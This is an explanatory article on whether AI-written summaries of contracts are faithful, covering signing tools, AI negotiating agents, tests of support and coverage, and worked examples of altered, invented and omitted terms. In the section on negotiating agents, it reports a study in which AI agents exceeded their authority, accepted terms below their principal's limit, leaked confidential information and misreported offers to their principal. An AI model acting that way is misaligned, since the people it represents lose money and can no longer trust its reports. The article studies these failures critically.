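# Faithfulness of AI-Generated Summaries of Contracts and Legal Documents

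## Approving a contract from an AI summary

A contract summary is a short account of an agreement, usually in everyday language, for someone deciding whether to accept it. Lawyers, letting agents and trade unions have long written such summaries. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce them in seconds, and software companies have started showing them to people at the moment of signing. A faithful summary contains nothing that the contract does not support and omits nothing that would matter to the reader's decision. Faithfulness is important because a signature ordinarily binds the signer to the contract, even if the summary was inaccurate or incomplete.

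In January 2026, Docusign, whose software businesses use to collect electronic signatures, announced an AI feature for signers. According to Docusign (2026), the signing screen offers a plain-language summary of the agreement and its key terms, and signers can type questions, such as what happens on cancellation or when a warranty expires. The feature launched in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and is now available worldwide for all "envelopes" (Docusign's word for a package of documents awaiting signature) in English. Some signers had already seen it before the announcement. In *How To Disable AI Summary?*, a June 2025 post on the company's user forum, bdwilliams (2025) complained that a summary prompt popped up at every signing. A moderator replied that senders could switch the feature off and that signers could choose not to click the button that generates a summary.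 Briefly's *Docusign's AI will now help you understand what you're signing*, citing the magazine Fast Company, describes a demonstration on a residential lease in which the software identified the rental period, the monthly rent and how responsibility for utilities was divided.

Docusign presents all this to signers as a way to help them understand agreements. It promises the businesses that send contracts and pay for the service faster completion and a higher conversion rate, meaning that more recipients sign. In *Trainer Tip*, Rodrigues (2026), a Docusign employee, advises customers to use the summaries for non-disclosure agreements, HR forms and leases, to build trust and improve completion rates.

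Docusign also cites a December 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans. Nearly 60% admitted they had agreed to terms they did not fully understand, and nearly 75% expected to feel more confident with an AI-written summary. These are a vendor's figures, and the 75% figure is about confidence, which a wrong summary could raise as easily as a right one. Docusign's announcement gives no error rate. Windows Central's *Would you trust AI to read a contract before you signed?* also distinguished confidence from accuracy in its coverage of the launch.

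A year before Docusign, Adobe (2025) added contract features to the AI assistant in its Acrobat software and released its own survey, in which nearly 70% of consumers had signed agreements without knowing all the terms. Adobe's signing product generates the summary only after the sender has sent the agreement, so the sender cannot check the summary first. Adobe warns users that summaries can be incomplete or inaccurate and that the agreement remains the authoritative text.

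### When an agent brings back the deal

Suppose a tenant asks an AI system to negotiate a lease. In legal terms, the tenant is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the system is an AI negotiating agent. The agent trades proposals with the landlord's software, then returns a thirty-page lease and a half-page report giving the rent, the length, the deposit and a cleaning fee the landlord agreed to drop, with a button marked "approve". The tenant has even less to go on than a Docusign signer, because the tenant saw none of the earlier drafts, doesn't know what the agent conceded, and relies on the agent's own account of the deal.

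Parts of this scene already exist. *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) describes CarEdge, a company that uses automated negotiation to help people buy cars. The best-documented trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which the company let its Claude agents trade employees' belongings for them. The agents of 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices.

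Longer agreements have so far appeared mainly in simulations. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Financial Times, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, some over employment contracts and leases. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents develop the contracts themselves, in forms ranging from formal notation to ordinary language.

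Such agents can close a deal without serving their principal well. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 openly available models on 1,435 bargaining scenarios, including refunds, medical bills and rental deposits, and checked each agreement against duties that agency law places on human agents. In 48% of the agreements across all models, the agent breached at least one duty by accepting terms worse than the principal's limit, exceeding its authority or disclosing confidential information. Liu ran the models with their step-by-step reasoning off or set low, so the figure probably overstates how often the strongest commercial systems of late 2026 would breach a duty.

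In Liu's set-up, an agent could pause and ask a simulated principal for consent, and the principal approved any offer that met its limit. Because that approval depended on the agent reporting the offer accurately, Liu counted the cases in which an agent sought approval for an amount that the other side had never offered. Such a misreport is easy to define and detect when the agent reports a single amount, but a summary of a thirty-page lease can misstate the document in many more ways.

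### Do people approve from summaries?

There is little direct evidence on how people approve contracts from AI summaries. Getting it would require an experiment that gave people a long contract and an AI summary, then recorded which they read and what they accepted. Project Deal did not test this, because its agents closed every sale without going back to their principals for approval (Anthropic added that real deployments should not work like this). One of its results is still relevant. Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model, and those participants got worse prices. For the same item, a seller with the stronger model received $2.68 more on average, where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. They were judging simple sales with the item and the price in plain view,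 and a poor bargain would probably be no easier to spot in a lease.

Docusign reports that only 2% of signers in its survey skip or skim agreements. Research on online terms of service suggests that the share is much higher there. *Demo* (2025), a paper about a browser extension that answers questions on such terms, cites work in which 86% of users spent under a minute reading and 93% accepted terms with deliberately unreasonable clauses. People surely take more care over a lease than over a website's terms, so the true share for signed contracts may lie between the two. But the 2% is self-reported and probably too low. People who would not have read the contract even without a summary are likely to see only the summary when both are on the same screen, if they read even that.

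Some lawyers expect people to approve contracts from AI summaries. In interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), four legal experts preferred AI summaries to a tool that fades out the less important words of the original. One reason given was that summaries are easier for users who might otherwise avoid reading.

The closest evidence on people who approve things professionally comes from surveys of company directors. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) found that 54% of directors who use AI use it to summarise board books, reports or documents. OnBoard, which sells board software, includes legal opinions and the background papers for mergers in this category. NHH's *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* reports a university survey in which three out of four board members said they used AI in their board work, with summarising among the main uses.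 Neither survey shows that directors vote on the summary alone, and many may read the full papers afterwards.

People were also approving negotiated deals with a summary available long before AI. When the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached a four-year agreement with the film studios in 2026, it released an 18-page summary, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Screen Daily reported that members then ratified the deal with 91.4% in favour. The vote does not show how many members read beyond the summary, but they were in the same position as an AI agent's principal, because the side that negotiated for them also described the deal that would bind them.

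Designers of AI agents also have a reason to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* observes that users sometimes stop paying attention when an agent asks permission for every step, and describes a mode of Anthropic's coding tool in which the user instead approves a whole plan at the start. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is now considering how often a negotiating agent should consult its user. When an agent makes fewer requests, each one has to cover more, and an agent that asks only once, at the end, has to describe the entire deal in as much text as the user is willing to read.

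Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs, some with highlighting or plain-language explanations, and then quizzed them. In the most successful design, which ended with a timed recap on slides, only 41.7% passed on the first attempt. The experiment measured understanding, not acceptance, and a privacy policy is not a negotiated contract, but the result suggests that clearer presentation alone will leave many readers with gaps in their understanding.

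### The parts of a contract

A few invented lines from a lease contain most of the vocabulary that a discussion of summaries needs:

> The Tenant shall pay the Rent on the first day of each month. "Rent" means £1,200 plus the service charge. The Tenant may end this lease after twelve months if the Tenant gives sixty days' written notice, except while any Rent is overdue. If Rent is more than seven days late, the Landlord may charge interest, up to £300 in any year.

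The duty to pay is an obligation, something a party must do, and drafters usually mark it with "shall" or "must". The right to leave after a year is a permission, marked by "may". It has a condition, sixty days' notice, which the tenant must meet before the permission takes effect, and an exception, which removes the permission while rent is overdue. Interest on late rent is a remedy, something one party can claim or do when the other breaks the agreement. The £300 is a cap, an upper limit on that remedy. The second sentence is a definition. It is easy to miss, but it raises the monthly payment above £1,200. It also affects the exception, because a tenant who has paid £1,200 but forgotten the service charge still has rent overdue and cannot leave.

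Qualifiers, such as conditions, exceptions, limits, deadlines and definitions, narrow what a term does. A term is material if it could change whether this particular reader accepts the contract, or on what conditions. The sixty days will matter a great deal to a tenant who expects to move for work next spring, but may not matter at all to one who plans to stay for ten years.

Clauses can also interact in ways that aren't apparent from reading any one of them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. A supplier could satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. The paper proposes AI agents that would draft clauses from the parties' intentions, explain them in ordinary language and look for cases like this before anyone signs. The parties would then be relying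 on the agents' explanation, which is itself a summary.

### How a language model summarises

A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To summarise a lease, the software gives the model an instruction and the text of the lease. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the summary is complete. The probabilities come from training, first on an enormous body of writing and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Models that "reason" first produce working notes by the same procedure.

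At each step in generating a summary, the model uses the words of the lease, so the result usually resembles that lease. It also uses patterns from its training texts, which include many ordinary leases. These two influences agree on ordinary clauses but can conflict on an unusual one, and the most likely-sounding sentence may then describe a typical lease instead of this one. The basic procedure doesn't check finished sentences against the clauses they summarize, although a developer can add a separate step that does.

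Shortening a document also requires choosing what to keep. A model can select what readers of leases generally need, but it can't account for the fact that a particular tenant may move next spring unless somebody supplies it. Project Swap gives a rough idea of how much a short conversation helps. After a five-minute chat about reading tastes, the agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A tenant's priorities are probably easier to identify than taste in books, but a five-minute chat won't reveal all of them either.

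Long contracts are also harder to summarise faithfully. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and some products split long documents or pass along only the passages that look relevant. This can separate a definition on page two from the clause on page forty that depends on it. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, notes that researchers have documented factual errors, vagueness and overgeneralisation in model-written summaries. Those summaries were of scientific work, so the finding shows what kinds of error to look for in contract summaries, but not how common they are.

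### From approving the summary to approving the contract

The legal effect of the tenant's click on "approve" depends on what the agent has already done. If the agent is waiting for an answer, the click authorises it to conclude the deal. If the agent has already agreed to the lease without authority, the click ratifies the agreement, meaning that the tenant, as principal, approves it after the fact. Ratification has its own legal rules about how much the principal needed to know. The two cases can look identical on the screen, and in both the tenant has approved thirty pages after reading half a page.

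The worry about this arrangement can be set out as an argument:

1. Principals approve contracts on the strength of summaries.
2. Summaries change or drop material terms.
3. Readers seldom notice.
4. Framing, meaning the choice of wording, order, tone and emphasis among statements that are each true, moves readers towards acceptance or away from it.

Therefore, a principal's approval of the summary may not be approval of the contract.

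Premises 2 and 3 depend on each other. A summary that omits the sixty days' notice does little harm to a tenant who notices the gap and opens the lease. Premise 4 could cause harm without them, since a principal might approve a lease if the report opens with the cleaning fee and mentions the notice period in its last line, but not if it gives the same facts in another order. All three depend on premise 1, because a bad summary is much less of a risk to a principal who reads the lease itself before approving it.

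All four claims concern how often or how strongly something happens, and the "may" in the conclusion covers a wide range of error rates. The conclusion is true even if only one summary in a thousand misstates a material term, but few people would go back to reading leases because of that. More probably would if the rate were one in five. A defender of summaries could also accept every premise and reply that, realistically, the signer would otherwise not read the contract at all, so even a flawed summary may leave them better informed. That reply works only if the summary doesn't make the signer more confident than they would have been with the contract unread.

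## What makes a summary of a contract faithful

A summary of a contract is faithful if it passes two tests, support and coverage. It passes the support test if every statement in it follows from the contract as written. It passes the coverage test if a reader could learn every material term of the contract from it.

Many people who build or study AI summaries call a summary "faithful" if the source supports everything it says, even if it leaves things out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, reprints the instructions for an automated "faithfulness" checker already in use, under which information missing from a note is not an error. Support is also easier to test than completeness. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no words to inspect, and that most automatic measures of factual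 accuracy examine only the words that are there. But support alone is far too weak a standard for someone about to sign a contract, because a summary of a lease that said only "This is a lease of a flat in Leeds" would meet it.

European Union law already applies something close to both tests to one kind of summary. A company that offers shares or bonds to the public usually has to publish a prospectus, a long document that opens with a summary. Under Article 7 of the Prospectus Regulation, those who produced the summary are liable for it only if it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent with the rest of the prospectus, or if it lacks key information that would help investors decide. But under the Regulation, the summary is judged together with the rest of the prospectus, and it must warn investors to base their decision on the whole document. A tenant who reads only a half-page summary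 needs a stricter standard, because they won't see what the other thirty pages would correct or add.

### Why coverage depends on the reader

No real summary can pass the coverage test for every possible reader. Suppose a contract settles ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tenant may keep a pet. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible contracts of this kind. A summary that answers only five of the questions fits 2⁵, or 32, of them, and the reader can't tell which one it describes. An editor can cut some of the repetition and padding in a real contract without losing any terms, but once the padding is gone, every further cut removes information the reader can't recover.

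*Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (2026) shows how a description can lose information about its source. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move digital money under fixed rules. They aren't legal agreements, but their behavior can be tested exactly. In the experiment, a language model wrote short descriptions of existing programs, and an AI system generated new programs from the descriptions. One description listed a program's operations but not who was allowed to use them, and an AI auditor found no contradictions in it. The program generated from it let only an owner pause and resume activity, and it matched the original on 25% of transactions. Someone who reads a summary of a lease similarly fills the gaps with whatever leases usually contain.

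What to keep, then, depends on who is reading. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, calls summarising a "lossy semantic compression depending on background knowledge" and gives a formula for the choice. The model treats a text as a collection of small units of information. If d is a unit's weight in the document and k is its weight in what the reader already knows, then the unit's importance is proportional to

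d^α / k^β

where α and β set how much each consideration counts. A term that every tenant expects, such as the duty to pay rent, has a high k and can safely get little space. A surprising term has a low k. Peyrard also suggests setting k low for whatever a particular user cares about, which moves those units up the list. Two people reading the same contract would then need different summaries.

For contracts, the weak part of this is d, which summarising software has usually estimated from how often a subject recurs. A notice deadline that decides whether a party gets paid may appear only once in forty pages. *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (2019) makes the related point that a summary must account for how important information is as well as how likely it is. A contract term's importance comes from what happens to the reader when it applies.

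### One clause and four bad summaries

Take a clause from a contract to supply industrial equipment:

> The Supplier shall indemnify the Buyer against third-party claims over Products made after 1 March 2026, up to $2 million, except where the Buyer modified the Product, and only if the Buyer notifies the Supplier within ten days of receiving the claim.

To indemnify someone is to cover their losses. A third-party claim comes from someone outside the contract, such as a worker injured by one of the machines. A faithful summary for the buyer might read: "The supplier covers outsiders' claims over products made after 1 March 2026, up to $2 million, but not if you modified the product or took more than ten days to report the claim." The summary has 33 words and the clause has 42, because four qualifiers in one sentence leave little to cut.

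Here are four worse ones.

| Failure | Summary for the buyer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered term | The supplier covers outsiders' claims over products made after 1 March 2026, up to $2 million, but not if you modified the product or took more than ten working days to report the claim. | The clause allows ten days, weekends included. |
| Invented term | The supplier covers outsiders' claims over products made after 1 March 2026, up to $2 million, but not if you modified the product or took more than ten days to report the claim. It will also replace the faulty products free of charge. | The clause contains no duty to replace anything. |
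| Omitted term | The supplier covers outsiders' claims over products made after 1 March 2026, up to $2 million, but not if you modified the product. | The notice deadline is missing. |
| Framing | You have up to $2 million of protection against outsiders' claims. It extends to every product made after 1 March 2026 that you have left unmodified, and all you need to do is report a claim within ten days of receiving it. | Each statement is true, but the limits sound like benefits. |

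A summary can be slanted and still be faithful as defined here. The framing example passes both tests, and so would a summary with the opposite slant: "You get nothing if you report a claim on day eleven, nothing for products you modified, nothing for products made on or before 1 March 2026, and never more than $2 million." A buyer could work out the same clause from either version.

A summary that leaves out the deadline fails on support as well as coverage, because it implies that the indemnity applies even when the deadline is missed. The error could therefore be counted as an omission or as an altered indemnity. Calling it an omission makes sense because adding the missing words would repair it, but researchers can reasonably choose either, so their error rates won't always be comparable. Adding only "conditions apply" would make the summary true, but the buyer still wouldn't know about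 the ten-day deadline.

Suppose an injured worker brings a $5 million claim over an unmodified machine made in April 2026 and wins in full. The buyer, who has read only the summary without the deadline, notifies the supplier on day 12, expecting the supplier to pay $2 million and to pay the other $3 million itself. If a court applies the clause as written, the supplier owes nothing and the buyer bears all $5 million, so the missing deadline has cost the buyer $2 million. The altered version would probably lead to the same loss, since day 12 normally falls within ten working days.

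A buyer can also roughly estimate the cost of the omission before signing. If there is a 5% chance of a claim this large during the contract, and a 50% chance that a buyer who doesn't know about the deadline will miss it, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $50,000. Both percentages are invented for the example. A buyer who knew about the deadline could avoid nearly all of that loss by telling its staff to forward claims the same day.

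### Material to whom?

The supplier has different priorities in the same clause. The cap matters a great deal, because without it the supplier would owe $5 million on this claim instead of $2 million. The deadline favours the supplier, so a supplier whose summary left it out would think the deal slightly worse than it was, but might also later pay a claim it could have refused.

Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *What to Read in a Contract?*, built a summarising system around this difference. They argue that one summary may not serve every party, because the parties have different rights and duties and care about them to different degrees. They hired three lawyers experienced in drafting and reviewing contracts to compare 3,300 sentences from 11 leases. The lawyers saw four sentences at a time and picked the most and least important to a named party. For tenants, prohibitions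 outranked entitlements in about 61% of comparisons between the two, while for landlords, entitlements outranked prohibitions in 56%.

These are modest majorities, and readers can't infer much about a sentence's importance from the fact that it is a prohibition. The lawyers' explanations are more useful. The lawyers considered how large the liability could be, so they ranked an unlimited indemnity above the cost of a tenant's alterations, and how probable the event was. Those are the two quantities in the buyer's $50,000. The indemnity example suggests adding a third factor, whether the reader could do anything about the term after learning of it.

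Even specialists agreed only moderately on what was important. When Sancheti and colleagues split the lawyers' judgments in half and compared the rankings from each half, the correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In earlier pilots, annotators rated importance on a scale from 0 to 5 and agreed poorly. So there is probably no single correct list of material terms for "the tenant", and lawyers can disagree about whether a summary is faithful.

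The study also supports the suspicion that repetition is a poor guide to importance. For summaries a tenth as long as the lease, choosing sentences at random scored 0.20 on a measure of how well a system ranks the important ones, where 1 is perfect. LexRank, an older method that favours sentences resembling many others, scored 0.23, and the system trained on the lawyers' choices scored 0.35. The small gap between LexRank and chance is more interesting than the absolute scores, from which little can be inferred about current models because these systems are all small or old by the standards of 2026.

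Before ranking the sentences in the leases, the researchers removed those that define terms and those that don't name a party. They would have removed the definition in the lease from the previous section, under which "Rent" means £1,200 plus the service charge. They would also have removed their own example of a sentence that requires someone to hand back the apartment "freshly renovated", because it doesn't mention the tenant. Both sentences could easily be material.

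Knowing which party the reader is also gives only a rough idea of which terms matter to them. A buyer that installs its own control software on every machine may well have modified all of them, which would make the indemnity worthless to it. The modification exception hardly matters to a buyer that resells the machines in their original crates. Both appear in the contract as "the Buyer", so a summariser can't tell from the contract which kind of buyer is involved.

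Lawmakers who require summaries have mostly prescribed a fixed list of what to include. *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018) requires telecoms companies to give consumers a short contract summary that includes at least the main features of the service, the price, the contract's length and the conditions for renewing and ending it. The list is the same for everyone, so customers can compare offers, but it isn't tailored to individual circumstances, such as a customer's plan to move abroad. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, acknowledged that summarising a contract's main elements is difficult even with a list to start from. The EU's rules for investors limit length instead. A prospectus summary may normally be no longer than seven A4 pages and describe no more than fifteen risk factors, so a company with more risk factors has to leave some out.

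Software can also learn the list from past practice. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in hospital summaries, assesses separately whether a fact belongs in the summary and whether it appears there. To decide whether a fact belongs, it uses clinicians' past summaries to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include it. A contract version could learn what lawyers usually tell tenants. That would be a reasonable default, but it would probably miss terms that matter only because of a particular tenant's plans.

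### What a faithful summary can still get wrong

A summary can be easy to read without being faithful. Manor and Li (2019), in *Plain English Summarization of Contracts*, collected 446 excerpts from contracts such as websites' terms of service, with plain-English summaries from two volunteer-run sites. Standard readability formulas, which use the lengths of words and sentences, rated the summaries as suitable for readers about six years younger than the originals. But one excerpt, about a company sharing information with its service providers, excludes advertisers and requires confidentiality, while its summary reads "Reddit shares data with third parties". The summary is short and simple but omits both qualifiers, and a readability formula can't detect the loss because it doesn't compare the summary with the original. People wrote these summaries, so the problem is older than language models.

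Faithfulness to a contract is also different from accuracy about the law. Suppose a gym's contract excludes liability for injuries caused by the gym's own negligence, a term that has no effect in English law. "The contract excludes the gym's liability for negligent injury" is a faithful summary, but "You can't sue if the gym's negligence injures you" is a false statement about the law. An injured member who had read only the faithful summary might still give up a valid claim. A summariser that can reliably add a note that the term has no legal force should do so, but the note needs checking against legislation because it can't be verified from the contract.

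A faithful summary also doesn't include advice on whether to sign. That decision depends on the price, the alternatives and perhaps the buyer's insurance, most of which the contract doesn't mention. *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, a 2022 law review article by Arbel and Becher, includes ranking contracts by quality among the things language models can do for consumers. A ranking is closer to advice than to summary, and it could be sound even if the accompanying summary were wrong.

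### Ambiguous terms and cross-references

The summaries above all omit an ambiguity in the indemnity clause. "Up to $2 million" could limit each claim or all claims together. If there are two $2 million claims, the readings differ by $2 million. A summary that gives the limit as "$2 million per claim" fails the support test because the clause doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each claim. Copying "up to $2 million" passes the test, but most readers won't notice the ambiguity. A faithful summary would mention it for a buyer who could face several claims, because it is material to them, but can probably leave it out for a buyer who expects one claim at most.

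Contracts can also be unclear because they contradict themselves. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of whether AI models can find discrepancies in contracts, treats inconsistent definitions of a key term or obligation in different parts of a contract as an ambiguity. A summary that gave only one of the definitions would be supported by one part of the contract and contradicted by another. A faithful summary reports the conflict here too, even though a court would eventually have to choose between the definitions.

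Cross-references cause a different problem. Suppose the indemnity clause began "Subject to section 14", and section 14 excluded all claims from outside the United States. A summary of the clause alone could restate it accurately and still mislead a buyer who sells in Canada. A summary should therefore be tested against the whole contract, including any document it incorporates. Sometimes that document is a set of standard terms on the supplier's website, which the summarising software may never have received. In that case, the summary should at least state that some of the terms are elsewhere and that it doesn't cover them.

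Repeating "subject to section 14" in the summary would be accurate but nearly useless to someone who won't open the contract. EU law bars prospectus summaries from cross-referencing other parts of the prospectus, and the rule remains in the June 2026 text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database.

### Should anyone summarise a contract?

Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, thinks summarizing contracts is a mistake. He gives two reasons in LegalSifter's blog post *Something Else to Not Use AI For* (2024). The first is that everything in a contract matters, as in software code, where leaving something out can have bad results. The second is that a summary usually has to change the words, which is dangerous because a different word can have a different legal effect.

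Adams had GPT-4 summarize a clause in which a consultant made six promises. The summary was readable and mostly right. But the contract required the consultant's work to "materially conform" to the specifications, which allowed for small defects, and the summary dropped "materially", so it allowed for none. It also left out a reference to another section and replaced three defined terms with "work". A 2026 model might well do better, but Adams's objection doesn't depend on the model. He describes it as an issue with contracts, not with ChatGPT.

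He recommends an outline instead, which describes the contract's structure and key points and refers the reader to the contract for the rest. His own outline of the clause keeps "materially" but omits the cross-reference that he criticises GPT-4 for dropping, which suggests that outlining has the same problem of deciding what to include. The advantage of an outline is that each entry has a clause number, but this helps only readers who look up the clause in the contract.

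The work of Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher contains the best reply to Adams, though it wasn't written as one and most of it came earlier. In their 2022 essay in The Regulatory Review, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, they start from the premise that very few people read consumer contracts before accepting them, and propose that machines do the reading. Decent evidence supports this premise. Manor and Li cite research in which up to 98% of users did not fully read the terms of service they accepted. In *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, Benoliel and Becher (2019) examined the sign-up agreements of 500 popular American websites and found that on average they were about as hard to read as academic journal articles.

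Arbel and Becher say AI will inevitably make mistakes. A review of their law review article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes their concern that oversimplified terms could leave consumers understanding less. After testing AI-generated summaries in *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher (2023) concluded that the summaries can't replace a qualified lawyer but could be an effective tool for everyday transactions in which nobody would hire one.

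Both sides accept that summaries lose information, but they disagree about two other assumptions. Adams assumes that the reader could and should read the contract, and calls it reckless not to. Arbel and Becher dispute this for consumers, who in practice will click "I accept" either way. They assume that a shortened contract can preserve what is essential, which Adams disputes because he doesn't think a contract has inessential parts.

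On the second premise, Adams is right that any term could matter to someone, but the coverage test does not require a summary to include every such term. In a real example from the 2022 essay, an AI summary of a tablet computer's licence reported that California law applied, with an exception for people living in the UK. It omitted the licence's exclusion of a United Nations convention on international sales. Although the summary lost information, it is hard to imagine anyone buying a different tablet because of that term. Still, important and unimportant terms can look alike in advance. A ten-day notice requirement can look like office procedure but become important when a $5 million claim arises. Adams's objection therefore works better as a warning that choosing terms is hard than as a reason never to try.

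Whether the first premise holds depends on the reader. Someone installing a phone app was never going to read the terms, so a decent summary is probably a gain. A company relying on a $2 million indemnity can read a 42-word clause or pay a lawyer to read it, and Arbel and Becher don't recommend using a summary in place of the lawyer. The tenant with an AI negotiating agent falls between the two. The thirty pages would take an evening to read and the rent alone is £14,400 a year, but many tenants would still just press "approve".

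## Altered and invented terms

Suppose a café hires an espresso machine on these terms:

> The Owner may inspect the Machine on two days' notice. The Hirer shall pay for repairs, except repairs needed because of fair wear and tear. If the Hirer cancels before 1 June, the Owner shall refund the Deposit, less reasonable cleaning costs.

A summary of a café's machine rental contract can misstate its terms in several ways. "You pay for repairs" drops a qualifier, and the café may end up paying for a worn-out pump that was the owner's responsibility. "If you cancel before 1 June, the owner may refund your deposit" changes one verb, so a refund the café is entitled to becomes optional. "If the owner cancels before 1 June, you get your deposit back" swaps the parties, so the café doesn't learn that it can cancel. "The owner may inspect your premises on two days' notice" extends the right to inspect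 from one machine to the whole café.

Replacing a legal phrase with an everyday one can also change the meaning. "Fair wear and tear" means gradual deterioration, so the summary "You pay for repairs, except damage from normal use" makes the exception too broad. If a barista cracks a coffee machine's glass panel while using it normally, the summary's exception would cover the repair, but the original exception for fair wear and tear would not.

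A summary would contain an invented term if it included the loan of another machine to the café during repairs. Many hire contracts probably include this term, but the café's doesn't.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in model output, has a similar list for summaries of financial texts. Its ten categories include facts attributed to the wrong party, flipped negations, omitted qualifiers, over-generalisation and merged claims. In a contract summary, a merged claim might say "You may cancel on two days' notice before 1 June", combining the notice period from the inspection clause with the date from the refund clause. A reader who searched the contract for either detail would find it.

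### Simplifying away the qualifiers

Some of the clearest examples come from privacy policies, which resemble contracts in their conditions, exceptions and defined terms. In *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, Dewri (2025) argues that models overstate people's rights when they simplify, because they replace weak verbs like "might" with strong ones like "must" and leave out exceptions. Dewri gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o the full privacy policy of IEEE, a professional association for engineers, and asked it questions.

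In response to one question, the model said that a user could opt out of data collection. The policy lets users correct their data and unsubscribe from messages, but it doesn't mention opting out of collection altogether. The model changed the option to unsubscribe into an invented right to opt out of collection.

Another question was whether IEEE would comply with a request to erase personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The model's answer began with "Yes" and left out the law's exceptions, such as data that an organisation must keep to meet a legal obligation. When Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the prompt, the model produced a paragraph about the exceptions. A more careful prompt also improved an answer about which data IEEE shares with third parties, but that answer was still incomplete.

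These are a few chosen examples from one policy and an old model, so they don't give an error rate. They do suggest why an instruction to be brief and plain is risky. In "reasonable cleaning costs", the word "reasonable" limits what the owner can deduct. Nothing in the instruction indicates this, and the word looks like padding that a good editor would cut from any other kind of document.

The same problem may occur in medicine. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 AI summaries of clinical trials from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on several kinds of faithfulness. Unsupported claims scored worst, averaging 1.55, while factual accuracy averaged 2.29. Summaries for patients did slightly worse on unsupported claims than those for other audiences, which the paper links to the extra paraphrasing that plain language requires. This is weak evidence because the difference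 was small and there was only one annotator, but contract summaries for consumers require the same kind of paraphrasing.

### Filling in what contracts usually say

Models are very good at guessing what a contract contains. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one negotiated clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and offered four possible answers. Lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time and lawyers 59%. Six language models averaged 88%, and a further test on 119 recent commercial contracts gave 87%.

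Much of this ability comes from knowing other contracts. When the models received only the contract's title and the dispute, they still scored 68%. They also used the contract's text, since their predictions shifted when the researchers rewrote a contract to favour the other party. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on an unusual one.

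A guess can also come from the wrong part of the same contract. In one of the three contracts, between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company, the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for unwanted stock at current prices, or at the cost of raw materials plus storage. In 84 runs, the models correctly predicted that the tea company had to pay. Asked how much, they chose the price listed in the first section in 81 of those runs and never chose the right answer. A summary that gave the listed price would look well sourced, because that price is in the contract.

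Arbel and Hoffman asked for guesses to find out whether judges could use them to fill gaps in contracts. A model should not guess when summarising, so the 88% figure does not measure how often models invent terms in summaries. The experiment does resemble the use of products that give the model only selected passages of a long contract. If the software fails to select a clause, the model does not receive it, as in the experiment, and may fill the gap with a guess.

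The guess is usually right, but that doesn't help much because a tenant can't tell which terms the model guessed and which it read in the lease. The guesses also fail most often on unusual terms, which a tenant most needs a summary to report. An invented term is hard to notice because it sounds like something a contract would include. Models have a related weakness when they check claims against court opinions. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted about 1% of the claims that an opinion contradicted, but nearly 10% of those that the opinion merely failed to support.

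Whether a summary has invented a term depends partly on convention. Suppose the café's contract also included the clause "The Hirer shall keep the Machine at 12 Mill Street". A lawyer would conclude that the café may not lend the machine to its other branch, but that follows only if the other branch is at a different address, which the contract doesn't specify. *Know Your Limits* (2026) used strict formal logic to re-examine ContractNLI, a collection of contracts paired with statements that may or may not follow from them. A substantial proportion of the legally sound conclusions depended on assumptions absent from the contract. A strict checker would count these conclusions as unsupported but a practical lawyer would not, so the two would report different error rates for the same summary.

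### The early clause-by-clause tests

Arbel and Becher, who defend AI summaries for everyday contracts, were also among the first to test them closely. For their 2023 chapter, they asked early models, including GPT-4 and the first versions of Claude, to make contracts simpler and shorter without losing information. On average, the models cut the contracts' length by 66.9% and reading time by nearly 15 minutes. Arbel and Becher concluded that the essential information survived largely intact, but they also reported that the models sometimes miscommunicated legal terms and occasionally presented information misleadingly.

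Arbel's website has an automatically generated digest of Arbel and Becher's chapter, which gives examples but advises readers to rely on the chapter itself. According to the digest, Arbel and Becher picked clauses that matter to consumers, had GPT-4 simplify them and compared the results with the originals.

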